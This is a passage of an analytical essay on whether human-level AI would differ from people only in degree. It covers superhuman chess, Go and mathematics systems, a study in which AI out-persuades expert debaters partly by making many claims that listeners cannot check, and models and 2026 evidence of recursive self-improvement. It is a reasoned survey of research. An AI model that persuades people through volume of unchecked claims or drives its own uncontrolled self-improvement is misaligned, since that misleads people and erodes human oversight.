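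He had not published the analysis, and other readers gave good reasons to doubt the conclusion. A list of great discoveries tends to name a few from each period, regardless of how many were made. The easiest discoveries also come first. A physicist who works on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, wrote that the first measurements were fairly simple and won a Nobel Prize. A few years later, a publishable experiment required stacking several sheets without letting them touch in the wrong places. The physicist asked whether anyone believed that science would keep its present pace if it shrank to its size in the 1700s.

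More research effort can have a large effect despite diminishing returns. On the estimate that Erdil and Besiroglu use, ten times as much research effort eventually makes the economy about twice as productive. George3d6's claim that 70 billion people would be little better than 7 billion therefore seems wrong, unless land and other resources ran short. If 10 million copies at human speed joined the world's 10 million researchers, total effort would be about 5.2 times as high, and productivity would eventually rise by about 70 per cent. At 1 per cent growth a year, productivity takes more than 50 years to rise that much. If the copies worked at ten times human speed, productivity would eventually be about 3.3 times as high.

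These figures assume that the copies are as useful as human researchers and have the equipment they need. Twenty copies of one system might pursue the same idea and find the same answer, making 19 of them redundant. Human researchers also duplicate each other's work. Several teams were racing to find the structure of DNA when Watson and Crick found it first. Copies with identical training would probably overlap more, although their owner could train them differently or assign them different problems.

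Coordination also gets harder as a group grows. Ten workers form 45 possible pairs, while ten million form about 50 trillion. Companies use managers and departments so that most pairs never need to talk, but useful information may then never reach the person who needs it. AGI copies would have an advantage because they could read far more of one another's work and might share some of it without words. Nobody has shown that this would let millions of them work together well.

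### When the claim would be right

Parity AGI would be little more than extra labour if each copy cost about as much as a person. If the hardware for one copy cost $15,000 and ran without a break for four years, it would cost about 43 cents an hour before electricity, well below the $2 that George3d6 gives for human labour. A copy that needed ten times as much computing would cost $4.30 an hour, and one that needed a thousand times as much would cost about $430. At that last price, an employer would use AGI only where people were scarce or very expensive.

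Even at $430 an hour, the claim might not hold for long. If the cost fell fourfold a year, it would be below two dollars an hour within four years. The claim would hold in the long run only if computing stopped getting cheaper while copies were still expensive, or if owners couldn't get enough chips and power to run many copies.

It could also be right if copies were cheap but lacked the other advantages. A system that could not keep what it learned would start every job as a newcomer, so a million copies would be like a million temporary staff. A system that ran only at human speed would be no faster than a person at work whose steps must be done in order.

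Finally, the economy may already have enough thinking and be short of something else. A town with a hundred idle architects and no bricks gains nothing from another hundred, however little they charge, unless one of them works out how to make bricks from local clay. Working that out takes no more intelligence than a good human architect has.

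## What machines that already beat people show about the gap

Views on the gap divide on three questions of fact: whether machines' leads over people are differences in degree or in kind, whether human-level AI would soon produce much smarter AI, and how much greater intelligence could achieve. There is already evidence on the first question, because machines now beat the best people at board games, some kinds of mathematics and changing people's minds in writing. In each field, it helps to ask how large the lead is, whether people can learn from the machine, and whether they could have matched it with more time.

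### Games

The best chess players can now hope for only an occasional draw against a top engine. Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and its advantage was one of degree. It examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person examining one position a second would need more than six years to match one second of its search. Early engines used human knowledge of chess and got their superhuman strength from computing power, according to *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023).

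DeepMind's AlphaZero is a better test, because its designers gave it the rules of chess but no human games or advice. It learned by playing 44 million games against itself in nine hours. A person who played ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play as many. The difference in experience is one of degree, but it might have produced ideas that no person could use.

Schut and colleagues tested whether top players could learn some of those ideas. AlphaZero represents each position as a long list of numbers. The researchers looked for patterns in these lists that marked the lines of play AlphaZero preferred, favouring patterns that involved the fewest numbers. They kept a pattern only if it contained information missing from a set of human games and if another AI system could learn it from examples. They then made puzzles from positions that illustrated each pattern.

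Four grandmasters, one rated 2600–2700 and three rated 2700–2800, first tried to solve a set of puzzles unaided. They then studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. The table gives their scores as numbers of puzzles, converted from percentages.

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
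| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| **Together** | 13 of 52 | 24 of 52 |

In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop forward to attack, provoked a pawn move in reply and then retreated. The grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to the square where AlphaZero's ended up. The pawn move weakened the shelter around the enemy king, so the seemingly wasteful detour made a queen sacrifice possible several moves later. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster called the move clever and explained why it worked. That player solved none of the first four puzzles on this idea and two of the next four.

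Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero's knowledge goes beyond what people know but that people can learn it. The study was small, though, and had no comparison group, so the second set of puzzles may have been easier. It also covered only ideas that another AI system had managed to learn, and AlphaZero may have others that are harder to teach. After studying, the players still missed more than half the puzzles, although some mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one.

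In 2016, AlphaGo astonished commentators with its 37th move in its second game of Go against Lee Sedol. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) later used a strong Go program to judge 5.8 million moves that professionals had played between 1950 and 2021. After superhuman programs appeared, the professionals made markedly better decisions and played more moves that nobody had played before. These new moves also tended to be better than those of earlier years. Some players may have memorised the machines' openings without understanding them, but people could clearly use much of what the machines had found.

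The machines also had weaknesses. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong American amateur, beat the superhuman program KataGo in 14 games out of 15. He slowly surrounded a group of its stones while making distracting moves elsewhere on the board. Researchers had found this tactic by training another program to look for flaws in KataGo's play. A moderately strong human player would have seen the danger. KataGo was far better than people at Go on average, but it had not learned everything they knew about the game.

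Machines took about four decades to cross the human range in chess and nearly five in Go, counting from the first complete Go programs in the late 1960s, because people needed that long to find good methods and build fast enough computers. Once it has both, a machine can cross that range quickly. AlphaZero started with random moves and overtook a leading chess engine in about four hours, with no sign that progress stops at the level of the best human player. But this speed doesn't show whether the machine's knowledge differs from people's in kind.

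The size of a lead doesn't show this either, because it depends on the game. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved in 2007 that draughts ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly. When the champion Marion Tinsley played their program Chinook in 1992, he won four games, lost two and drew 33. Even a perfect program could not have beaten him by much, however differently from a human it played.

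### Mathematics in 2026

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, said of AI's recent progress in mathematics, "This is a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment." De Toffoli and Duede (2026) quote him in *After Math* and ask whether mathematics is about to be "solved", as many people say chess and Go have been. One difference is that a proof, unlike a chess move, is supposed to consist of reasons.

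In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a language model had settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a fairly well-known problem in geometry. On 8 September the company released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that it can in the "forced" version of the problem, in which something pushes on the fluid from outside.

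OpenAI followed this in October with 722 manuscripts. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* counts 706 separate results in them, while Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Quanta counted 377. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and implies that the number of primes below any given number is as close as possible to a known estimate.

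AI crossed the range of human ability much faster in mathematics than in chess. GPT-4, released in 2023, earned only four of the ten points that a well-educated adult would get for mathematics on Hendrycks and colleagues' test. Less than four years later, AI systems were answering questions that the best mathematicians had failed to answer, sometimes with expert guidance. Greater spending on computing power is part of the explanation. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, it grew more than three thousandfold in three and a half years. Chess computers took four decades to become a million times more powerful.

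### How far people have checked the proofs

Most of the major results come with code in Lean, a programming language for proofs. A small program called the kernel accepts the code only if every step follows by the rules of logic. Kernels can have bugs, so mathematicians also check the code with independently written kernels. Someone must still confirm that the theorem in the code matches the problem people wanted to solve.

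The code may also prove the theorem in a different way from the accompanying paper. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found that this had happened with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. Hansen thinks the code contains a valid solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI said its models might have produced two different proofs. The theorem has therefore probably been proved, but people who study the 166-page paper may not be studying the proof that the computer checked.

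On 20 November, Tao ranked three new results by how well mathematicians understood them (*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The best understood concerns the Euler equations, a simpler, frictionless version of the Navier–Stokes equations. The table shows how far those three results and two of OpenAI's had been checked by late November.

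| Result | Check by computer | What people can read |
|---|---|---|
| Euler equations, unforced | Code available in Lean | A human-readable proof |
| Navier–Stokes, forced | Lean accepts the code | A 166-page paper that does not match the code |
| Navier–Stokes, unforced | Part of the calculation not yet released | A 79-page paper |
| Yang–Mills theory, existence | About a million lines of Lean | A 1,147-page proof, not yet public |
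| Riemann hypothesis | Several independent checkers accept the code | An unfinished guide |

The many smaller results from October are less certain. Kevin Buzzard, a specialist in Lean at Imperial College London, wrote on 12 November that nobody had yet run the strictest tests on many of them.

### New ideas or more work

The Yang–Mills result looks most like a difference in degree. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and OpenAI's model proved that the theory is mathematically sound. A separate part of the Millennium problem remains open. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, said that Balaban's programme was very complicated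 but had no obvious obstacle. He thinks ten Balabans would have finished it by the 1990s. If he is right, people already had the necessary concepts but lacked the helpers and time to complete the proof.

The fluid results also began with human ideas. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had found a way to look for breakdowns in such equations, and Buckmaster and Alpöge spent about a year developing it with Claude. OpenAI says its effort began on 1 September, a week before the announcement. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI used 10,000 AI agents. If all of them ran day and night for that week, they did 1.68 million hours of work, or 840 years of full-time work for one person. Credit is also disputed because of questions about unpublished work by outside mathematicians, so it is uncertain how much of the approach was the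 model's own.

The Riemann proof is harder to classify. The mathematician Terence Tao said in March that a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio says the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, which suggests new connections between known methods. Understanding AI reports that the proof is still too long and rough for anyone to tell whether it contains ideas mathematicians can use elsewhere.

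Alpöge chose the approach and steered Claude towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced me", he wrote, and supplied key steps that he did not yet fully understand. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that he warned his summary of those steps might make no sense. This is the strongest case so far of a machine producing mathematical ideas that its human partner could not fully follow.

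But Alpöge had not had long to study them, and much of the difficulty seems to come from clutter. He said that the code was "full of garbage" and that he expected most of the argument to turn out to be unnecessary. The original proof has about 17 million lines. At ten seconds a line, a person working full-time would need almost 24 years to read it. Within days, one team had cut it to about 76,000 lines (Datta, 2026, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*), which would take just over five weeks to read at the same speed.

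People have also started to explain the proof, since reading every line is not the same as understanding it. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page draft guide in the style of traditional number theory, written with the help of three AI systems. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims but proves none of them outright. If mathematicians can turn the whole argument into a theory that students learn, Claude's lead will have been in discovery, as Einstein's was with general relativity.

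No one can know how long people would have taken without AI. Tao had recently guessed that even an AI-assisted proof might not come until 2050. Alessandro Masullo had written a 940-page draft proof without AI, and a colleague released it hours after Alpöge's announcement. Within about eight hours, several readers had used AI models to find problems in it. The draft may still be repairable, and if it is, one person will have reached the same theorem by human methods.

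### Persuasion

Researchers have directly tested why AI models are more persuasive than people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and then rated it again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

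The human persuaders included members of the public, the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 people, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how many points each group moved people's views, compared with the control group.

| Persuader | Average shift in points |
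|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI at human speed and message length | about 9.7 |
| AI without limits | about 13.9 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours with the AI that had beaten them. They could question it, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. Afterwards they made 54 per cent more factual claims per conversation, but their gain in persuasiveness was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

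The next test suggests that the AI led the coached debaters because it wrote more and faster, rather than because it knew something about persuasion that people could not learn. The AI normally wrote 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write at about the debaters' length and speed, its lead disappeared. A debater could write a reply as long as the AI's in about nine minutes, but few people would wait that long. Six debaters writing parts of the same reply could produce as many words in 95 seconds, though nobody tested such a team.

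Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from the number of claims it can make. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation when it had no limits and about 12 when slowed down. Across groups, the number of claims predicted the shift in views very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were poor at spotting false claims, so the AI's lead does not imply better judgement about politics.

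In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21 pence on average, and professional canvassers from a firm that used to fundraise for the charity raised them by about 7. Hackenburg and colleagues did not slow the AI down in this experiment, so speed may not explain its whole lead. Between five and ten months after the political conversations, the AI's average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. Models newer than those in the study might argue better as well as faster, and researchers could test this by slowing them down in the same way.

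### Forecasting

In forecasting, even a perfect machine might lead by very little. Tournaments often use the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. Suppose every event in a tournament has a 70 per cent chance of happening, and no available information could improve on that figure. A forecaster who always says 70 per cent will average

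0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.21

If each event has a 70 per cent chance of happening, the best possible forecaster always says 70 per cent and has an average squared error (Brier score) of 0.21. A forecaster who always says 60 per cent averages 0.22, and someone who knows nothing and always says 50 per cent averages 0.25. The best possible forecaster is therefore only 0.01 ahead of a fairly good one, and does worse whenever the event fails to happen, which is 30 per cent of the time. It would take about 340 unrelated questions for the expected lead to be twice its usual random error.

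The mathematics results are a real example. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in such tournaments, had given a 10 per cent chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. If mathematicians accept the Riemann proof, those forecasts will score 0.81, which is very poor. But events with a 10 per cent chance should happen one time in ten, so this one outcome can't show that the superforecasters were mistaken.

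A small lead in a forecasting tournament is therefore weak evidence that a machine is only slightly better at understanding the world. A large lead would be more informative. If the best human forecasters gave a probability of 70 per cent on thousands of questions, and a machine gave probabilities close to 0 or 100 per cent and was nearly always right, the machine must have found a pattern that people had mistaken for chance. People might still be able to learn the pattern, as they learned to predict eclipses.

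### What a difference in kind would look like

Persuasion gives the clearest evidence for a difference in degree, because the AI's lead disappeared when the researchers removed its advantages in speed and length. The same test could help in mathematics. OpenAI might give one agent the 840 years' worth of work that its 10,000 agents could have done in a week, or only the five years' worth that a mathematician might spend on a problem. If the agent still found a proof with five years' worth of work, numbers and speed could not explain the result, but the quality of its ideas might.

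The grandmasters' remaining mistakes and the parts of the Riemann proof that nobody yet understands are the two results that could point to a difference in kind, but neither is strong evidence. The grandmasters studied only a few examples of each idea, whereas a chess student may study openings for years, and mathematicians have had the Riemann proof for only days. Even a long failure to find a readable proof would not settle the question. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map by having a computer check well over a thousand cases. Nobody has since found a proof short enough to check by hand, but their program only worked through a list, so the lack of a short proof is not a sign of thinking that people can't follow.

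Unambiguous evidence of a difference in kind would have to rule out the possibility that people fail to grasp a machine's method only because it is too long. Suppose a machine solved a wide range of problems, including new ones, using one short principle. Suppose the best specialists then spent years studying the principle, with the machine as their tutor and any notes and software they wanted, but could only follow its instructions by rote and never learned to apply the principle to a new problem. Suppose also that another AI system, running no faster than a person, learned it from the same lessons. The obstacle would then seem to be something about human minds, since the lessons worked and speed was not needed.

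Deutsch could still reply that people needed a better explanation or another century, and no experiment could rule that out. But his reply would become less convincing if the same thing happened with one principle after another.

Games and mathematics are good places to look for such a principle, because people can confirm that a machine outperforms them there before they understand how. A checkmate is final whether or not the loser sees how it happened, and the proof checker Lean can verify a proof that nobody has read. In a field such as foreign policy, people might be unable to distinguish advice too deep for them to understand from bad advice.

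## Whether human-level AI would soon lead to much smarter AI

If the first AGI designed a successor far more capable than any human expert within months, it would matter little whether the first AGI was itself smarter than people. A study that found it no smarter than a person would be correct but soon out of date. If the same step took fifty years, people would spend decades alongside AGI of roughly their own ability, and its main effect might be the extra labour it supplied.

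### The argument for an intelligence explosion

Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off a chain of ever better ones, but his argument leaves out how large each improvement would be. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10 per cent more capable, and each later gain is half the one before. The total gain would then stay below 22 per cent, however many machines followed. If every machine instead managed 10 per cent, the twenty-fifth successor would be almost eleven times as capable as the first machine. Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, calls this the question of "returns on cognitive reinvestment", or how much ability a machine gains by using its ability to improve itself.

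Chalmers made the missing premises explicit in 2010. He calls his three stages AI (at the human level), AI+ (above the most intelligent human) and AI++ (at least as far above that person as that person is above a mouse). To get from AI to AI+, he assumes that people will build the first AI by an extendible method, which he defines as "a method that can easily be improved, yielding more intelligent systems" (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012). Writing software is probably extendible, but having children isn't, because parents produce human-level intelligence without knowing how to produce a higher level.

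Chalmers's argument for the step from AI+ to AI++ relies on his proportionality thesis, which *Why AI may not foom* discusses. The thesis holds that increases in intelligence, or at least those of a certain sort, always lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If so, the gains compound like the steady 10 per cent in the example. But intelligence has no agreed unit, so it is hard to say what would count as a proportionate increase, let alone test whether one would occur.

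### A model of the feedback loop

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, avoid this problem by measuring research output instead of intelligence. They imagine AI systems that can do everything human AI researchers do, and assume that the number of chips stays fixed. All progress then comes from better software, which includes algorithms, training methods and data. They count software as having doubled when the same chips can do twice as much AI research.

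The model depends on a single number, *r*, which is how many times software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative effort means all the work anyone has ever done in the field. To double software once, researchers must multiply this total by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new work as the one before. The AI workforce has also become twice as productive in the meantime. Therefore

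time for next doubling ÷ time for last doubling = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(−(1 − 1/r))

The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes 30 days.

| r | Length of the first five doublings, in days | Doublings completed in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30, 21, 15, 11, 7.5 | No limit after day 102 |
| 1 | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 12 |
| 0.7 | 30, 40, 54, 73, 98 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 30, 60, 120, 240, 480 | 3 |

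If *r* is 2, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings would take only 3.4 times as long as the first. If *r* is 1, growth is exponential, and software becomes about 4,000 times as good in a year. If *r* is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and progress soon becomes very slow.

Progress could still be fast for a while if *r* is below 1. At 0.7, software would improve about thirtyfold in the first year. Eth and Davidson think this is roughly how much the best AI systems have recently improved each year from software, hardware and spending combined. The thirtyfold improvement would also start from systems that could already do all AI research.

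No real process could follow the top row to infinity. In the model, the twenty-first doubling of software quality takes only 42 minutes, whereas training a large AI system can take months. Signals need time to cross a chip, and a fixed set of chips can run only a finite number of different programs, one of which must be the best. As software approaches that best program, *r* must fall towards zero. Genewein and colleagues expect growth of this kind to level off into an S-shaped curve, as it usually does in nature, but they don't know when.

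AI may be able to improve well beyond the first human-level systems. Eth and Davidson estimate that a brain performs about 10²⁴ operations between birth and productive adulthood. By 2025, companies were using close to 10²⁶ operations to train their largest models. If those estimates are right, training would have to become about a hundred times more efficient just to match human learning.

### Estimates of *r*

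Researchers can estimate *r* from human work by comparing how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew. Eth and Davidson collected estimates from several fields, and Epoch AI produced most of these estimates.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a method for allocating resources) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
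| Solvers for logic puzzles | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Image recognition is probably the closest to today's AI, but its estimate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 2.4. The figures also rely on the number of researchers or graduates as a measure of research effort. Eth and Davidson raise their estimate to between 1 and 4, mainly because these studies leave out some ways of improving software. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had more computing power for experiments every year, while the model holds computing power fixed.

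In a follow-up from the same year, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden used a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They guessed that fully automating AI research had about a 60 per cent chance of producing more than three years of AI progress in one year, and a 20 per cent chance of producing more than ten.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that *r* is about 1. They use an estimate that the computing power needed for a given result falls to a third each year, and they assume that research effort triples each year. Other estimates of the improvement in algorithms range from 1.5 times a year for small models to ten times a year for the whole process of building a model. With the same growth in effort, *r* would be about 0.4 at the low end and 2.1 at the high end. Every recent range includes values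 on both sides of 1, so the data are not yet enough to distinguish an explosion from a slowdown.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that supporters of the intelligence explosion hypothesis have too little evidence for the growth they assume. He also argues that ideas get harder to find and that bottlenecks would slow AI's self-improvement.

Ideas get harder to find in many fields. Economists led by Nicholas Bloom calculated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. But *r* already includes this effect, and it can be above 1 even when each doubling takes more work than the last. Harder ideas prevent an explosion only if the difficulty grows faster than the AI workforce's output. Eth and Davidson estimate that each doubling of cumulative research spending on graphics chips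 halved the cost of computing about five times between 2006 and 2022, so results grew faster than effort even as chip research became much harder.

Limited computing power is a more serious problem. AI researchers test their ideas by training models, so a million extra researchers might spend most of their time waiting for chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only about 10 per cent of its research computing power on final training runs and the rest on experiments. Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and that small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But some algorithms are better only at large scale, so a lab might need more chips to find or use them.

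AI might also improve only part of the process, and the rest would limit the total gain, as happens in the wider economy. If AI made one of two equally expensive training steps a hundred times cheaper, the total cost would fall by less than half. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up until AI has made the improvements it is good at.

Thorstad's complaint about weak evidence is a fair reply to anyone who treats an explosion as certain, because people did nearly all the research behind the estimates of *r*. But the same uncertainty makes it hard to rule out an explosion.

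### What the 2026 evidence shows

Many writers call this feedback loop recursive self-improvement, or RSI. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, notes that some people use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others use it only for AI that improves itself without people or at an ever-increasing rate. The loop clearly exists in the first, broader sense, and the dispute is about how strong it is.

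Cunningham and colleagues split the loop into three links and multiply their strengths:

return to research × effect of more capable AI on research × effect of better algorithms on AI's capability

The loop sustains itself if the product is greater than 1. With their figures for the first and last links, that would require each extra point on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimate an increase of about 9 per cent, so the loop has about three-fifths of the strength it needs. The estimate comes from a fourfold rise in productivity over 16 points of progress since February 2025, or about 9 per cent per point, compounded.

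The fourfold rise is the weakest part of this calculation. It comes from a survey of Anthropic's own staff, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. METR's reviewers had already warned, in their May 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report, that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately. But Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to grow as AI takes over more of the work, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining loop in the near future.

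Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, thinks the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Much of the difference could come from the productivity figure. If 16 points of progress had made researchers only 1.5 times as productive, Cunningham and colleagues' formula would require the loop to be about six times stronger. The 1.5 figure is within the range of 1.4 to 2 times that technical workers reported in another METR survey.

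Naam also argues, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, that AI can still automate only short pieces of research, that further gains need far more computing power and money, and that progress had shown no sign of speeding up by September. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas add that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last. Dwarkesh Patel replies that AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from useless to solving famous problems within a few years by combining ingenuity with great persistence. But a computer can check a proof with little computation, while testing a new way to train a large model may require training one.

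A small test supports Naam's view of what AI agents can do alone. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster, and that each 1 per cent gain took people about 16 hours of work, or $2,500. At that rate, the whole speed-up would have taken one person nearly three years of full-time work. METR gave six AI models the already fast program and up to $10,000 each, enough to pay people for a gain of about 4 per cent. The models made only small contributions.

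Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such agents to robots that help pick apples. Once robots that reach only the lower branches have picked them bare, another robot of the same height won't help, but a taller one will. The result could therefore change with each new generation of models.

AI companies increasingly use AI in their own research. According to figures that Cunningham and colleagues take from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for the Claude models of 2025. A chart that Willison reproduces shows the median OpenAI researcher's spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600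 a day in late August. However, more code and spending need not mean proportionately faster progress.

Anthropic's more direct measure was whether AI had sped up the company's research enough to produce two years of progress in one. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic said in August 2026 that it did not believe its models had reached that point. METR then spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing staff.

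METR's report, published on 5 November, came to a different conclusion. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR estimated more broadly that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and attributed about 80 per cent of it to AI. If that is right, without AI's help Anthropic would have been improving its models only about 1.2 times as fast as before.

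Outsiders cannot check the 80 per cent figure because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would help other companies go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI is speeding up research but "it's hard to say exactly how much". METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

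The size of an acceleration also depends on when it is assumed to have begun. Using Anthropic's earlier figures for Mythos Preview, *Over eight months of progress in two* shows that progress became 1.86 times as fast if the new trend starts with Claude Opus 4.5, but 4.28 times as fast if it starts with the next model, Opus 4.6. Human discoveries can speed up progress too. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

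Progress can double without becoming self-sustaining, so METR's result is consistent with that of Cunningham and colleagues. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) applies the idea of a reproduction number, from epidemiology, to AI progress. Suppose people's work brings one unit of improvement in each development cycle, and every improvement leads to half as much improvement in the next cycle. The total from each unit is 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or 2, so progress settles at twice its old rate. If every improvement led to nine-tenths as much in the next cycle, progress would be ten times as fast but still depend on people. It would become self-sustaining only if every improvement led to at least as much in the next cycle.

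METR saw no major obstacle to continued progress over the following 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion and had changed its mind several times about possible obstacles. Most of the contributions it found came from people using AI as an assistant. The strongest evidence for a self-sustaining loop would be progress that kept accelerating while the human workforce and the supply of chips grew no faster than before.

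### What researchers expect

Researchers have long disagreed about how soon superintelligence would follow human-level AI. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled AI researchers and other experts on this question in 2012 and 2013. The median answers were a 10 per cent chance within two years and a 75 per cent chance within thirty. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the median researcher gave a 60 per cent chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions within thirty years of human-level AI.

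Opinions on the intelligence explosion are just as divided. A survey of researchers who had published at two 2015 machine-learning conferences asked about an argument that using AI to do AI research could make technical progress more than ten times as fast within five years. About 29 per cent thought the argument was likely to be broadly correct, 21 per cent thought the chance was about even, and half thought it was unlikely. In 2022 the median answer was "about even".

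Experts in more recent surveys have been more worried, but these samples are smaller and less representative. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reports that 23 of 25 experts in a 2025 survey said automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion. Many people who consider an explosion improbable could agree, since the statement is only that one could happen.

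In September 2026 more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, published the paper *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They argue that one organisation could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, according to Srugim's *מיליוני חוקרים דיגיטליים* ("Millions of digital researchers"). They want governments to require regular reports on automated research, put independent inspectors inside companies and limit how fast advanced systems improve. These proposals make sense even if it is uncertain whether an explosion would happen, because there might be little time to act once one had begun.

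METR's November report led some forecasters to expect rapid change sooner. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, TheZvi notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. According to TheZvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, Christiano, who argued in 2018 against a sudden leap, now thinks very rapid progress will come very soon. TheZvi still puts the chance that AI will be able to fully automate AI research in 2027 at under 50 per cent.

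### Faster progress and a different kind of mind

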